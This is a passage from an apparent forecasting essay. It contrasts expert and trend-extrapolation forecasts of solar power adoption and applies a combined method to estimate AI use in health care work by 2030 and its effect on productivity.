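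Smooth curves have the opposite fault of leaving out steps altogether. *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015) extended solar's past growth of 42.5 percent a year and found that solar would supply 20 percent of the world's energy in 2027, though it offered this as an illustration, not a forecast. In 2025, solar supplied about 2 to 4 percent of all energy, depending on how it is counted, and its output was growing by about 27 percent a year. Electricity is only about a fifth of the energy people use, so the curve leaves out the many cars, boilers and furnaces that would have to switch to electricity before solar could supply 20 percent of the total.

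The IEA far underestimated how many solar panels people would install, while the curve gave much too high an estimate of how much of the energy system they would replace. A similar split is likely with AI, where forecasts of sales may be too low even when forecasts of the effect on a whole sector are too high.

### Combining the two kinds of forecast

Specialists seem to be better at describing a technology than at predicting its price. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes work by Sievert and colleagues, who asked experts how complex each part of a technology was and how much customers needed it adapted. The researchers took the rate of cost reduction from the history of similar technologies. For solar panels, onshore wind and one type of mirror-based solar plant, the projected ranges overlapped actual costs by 83 to 100 percent. The test was done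 after the fact and covered only three technologies, but asking experts to describe a technology and using history to estimate how fast its costs will fall makes sense for AI too.

A reasonable rule is to use the sector check first to exclude outcomes that no known route can reach by the forecast date. For the rest, the forecaster would average the specialists' estimate with an extrapolation of recent growth, then widen the range because experts' ranges have been too narrow.

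Solar provides a rough test. Take the specialists' forecast from 2017 as flat installations of 97 GW, and the trend as growth of 27 percent a year. Their geometric mean (the square root of the two multiplied together) is 139 GW for 2020, very close to the 135 GW that companies installed. For 2025 it is 252 GW, less than half the actual figure. Equal weights therefore worked over three years but gave the specialists too much influence over eight. The 2030 scenarios have just over three years left, a period in which orders and approvals already under way settle a good deal. (Firms' plans to adopt AI, which look only six months ahead, have been fairly accurate.)

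The rule can be applied to the share of affected health care work that people will do with AI at the start of 2030. Its first step excludes undiscovered medicines but little of the work that staff do. The central sector estimate was 30 percent. If use starts at 10 percent in mid-2026 and its log-odds rise by 0.49 a year, the recent rate among American employees, it reaches 38 percent. Averaging this with the sector estimate on the log-odds scale gives 34 percent. Using the growth rate for hours of use instead, about 0.3 a year, gives 24 percent and lowers the average to 27 percent.

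The central estimate of 30 percent therefore holds up, but the original range of 15 to 45 percent is probably too narrow. A range of 10 to 60 percent would cover both no progress and the extreme scenario's rate of adoption. With the other central values unchanged, 60 percent would raise health care's addition to economy-wide TFP from 0.12 to 0.24 percent.
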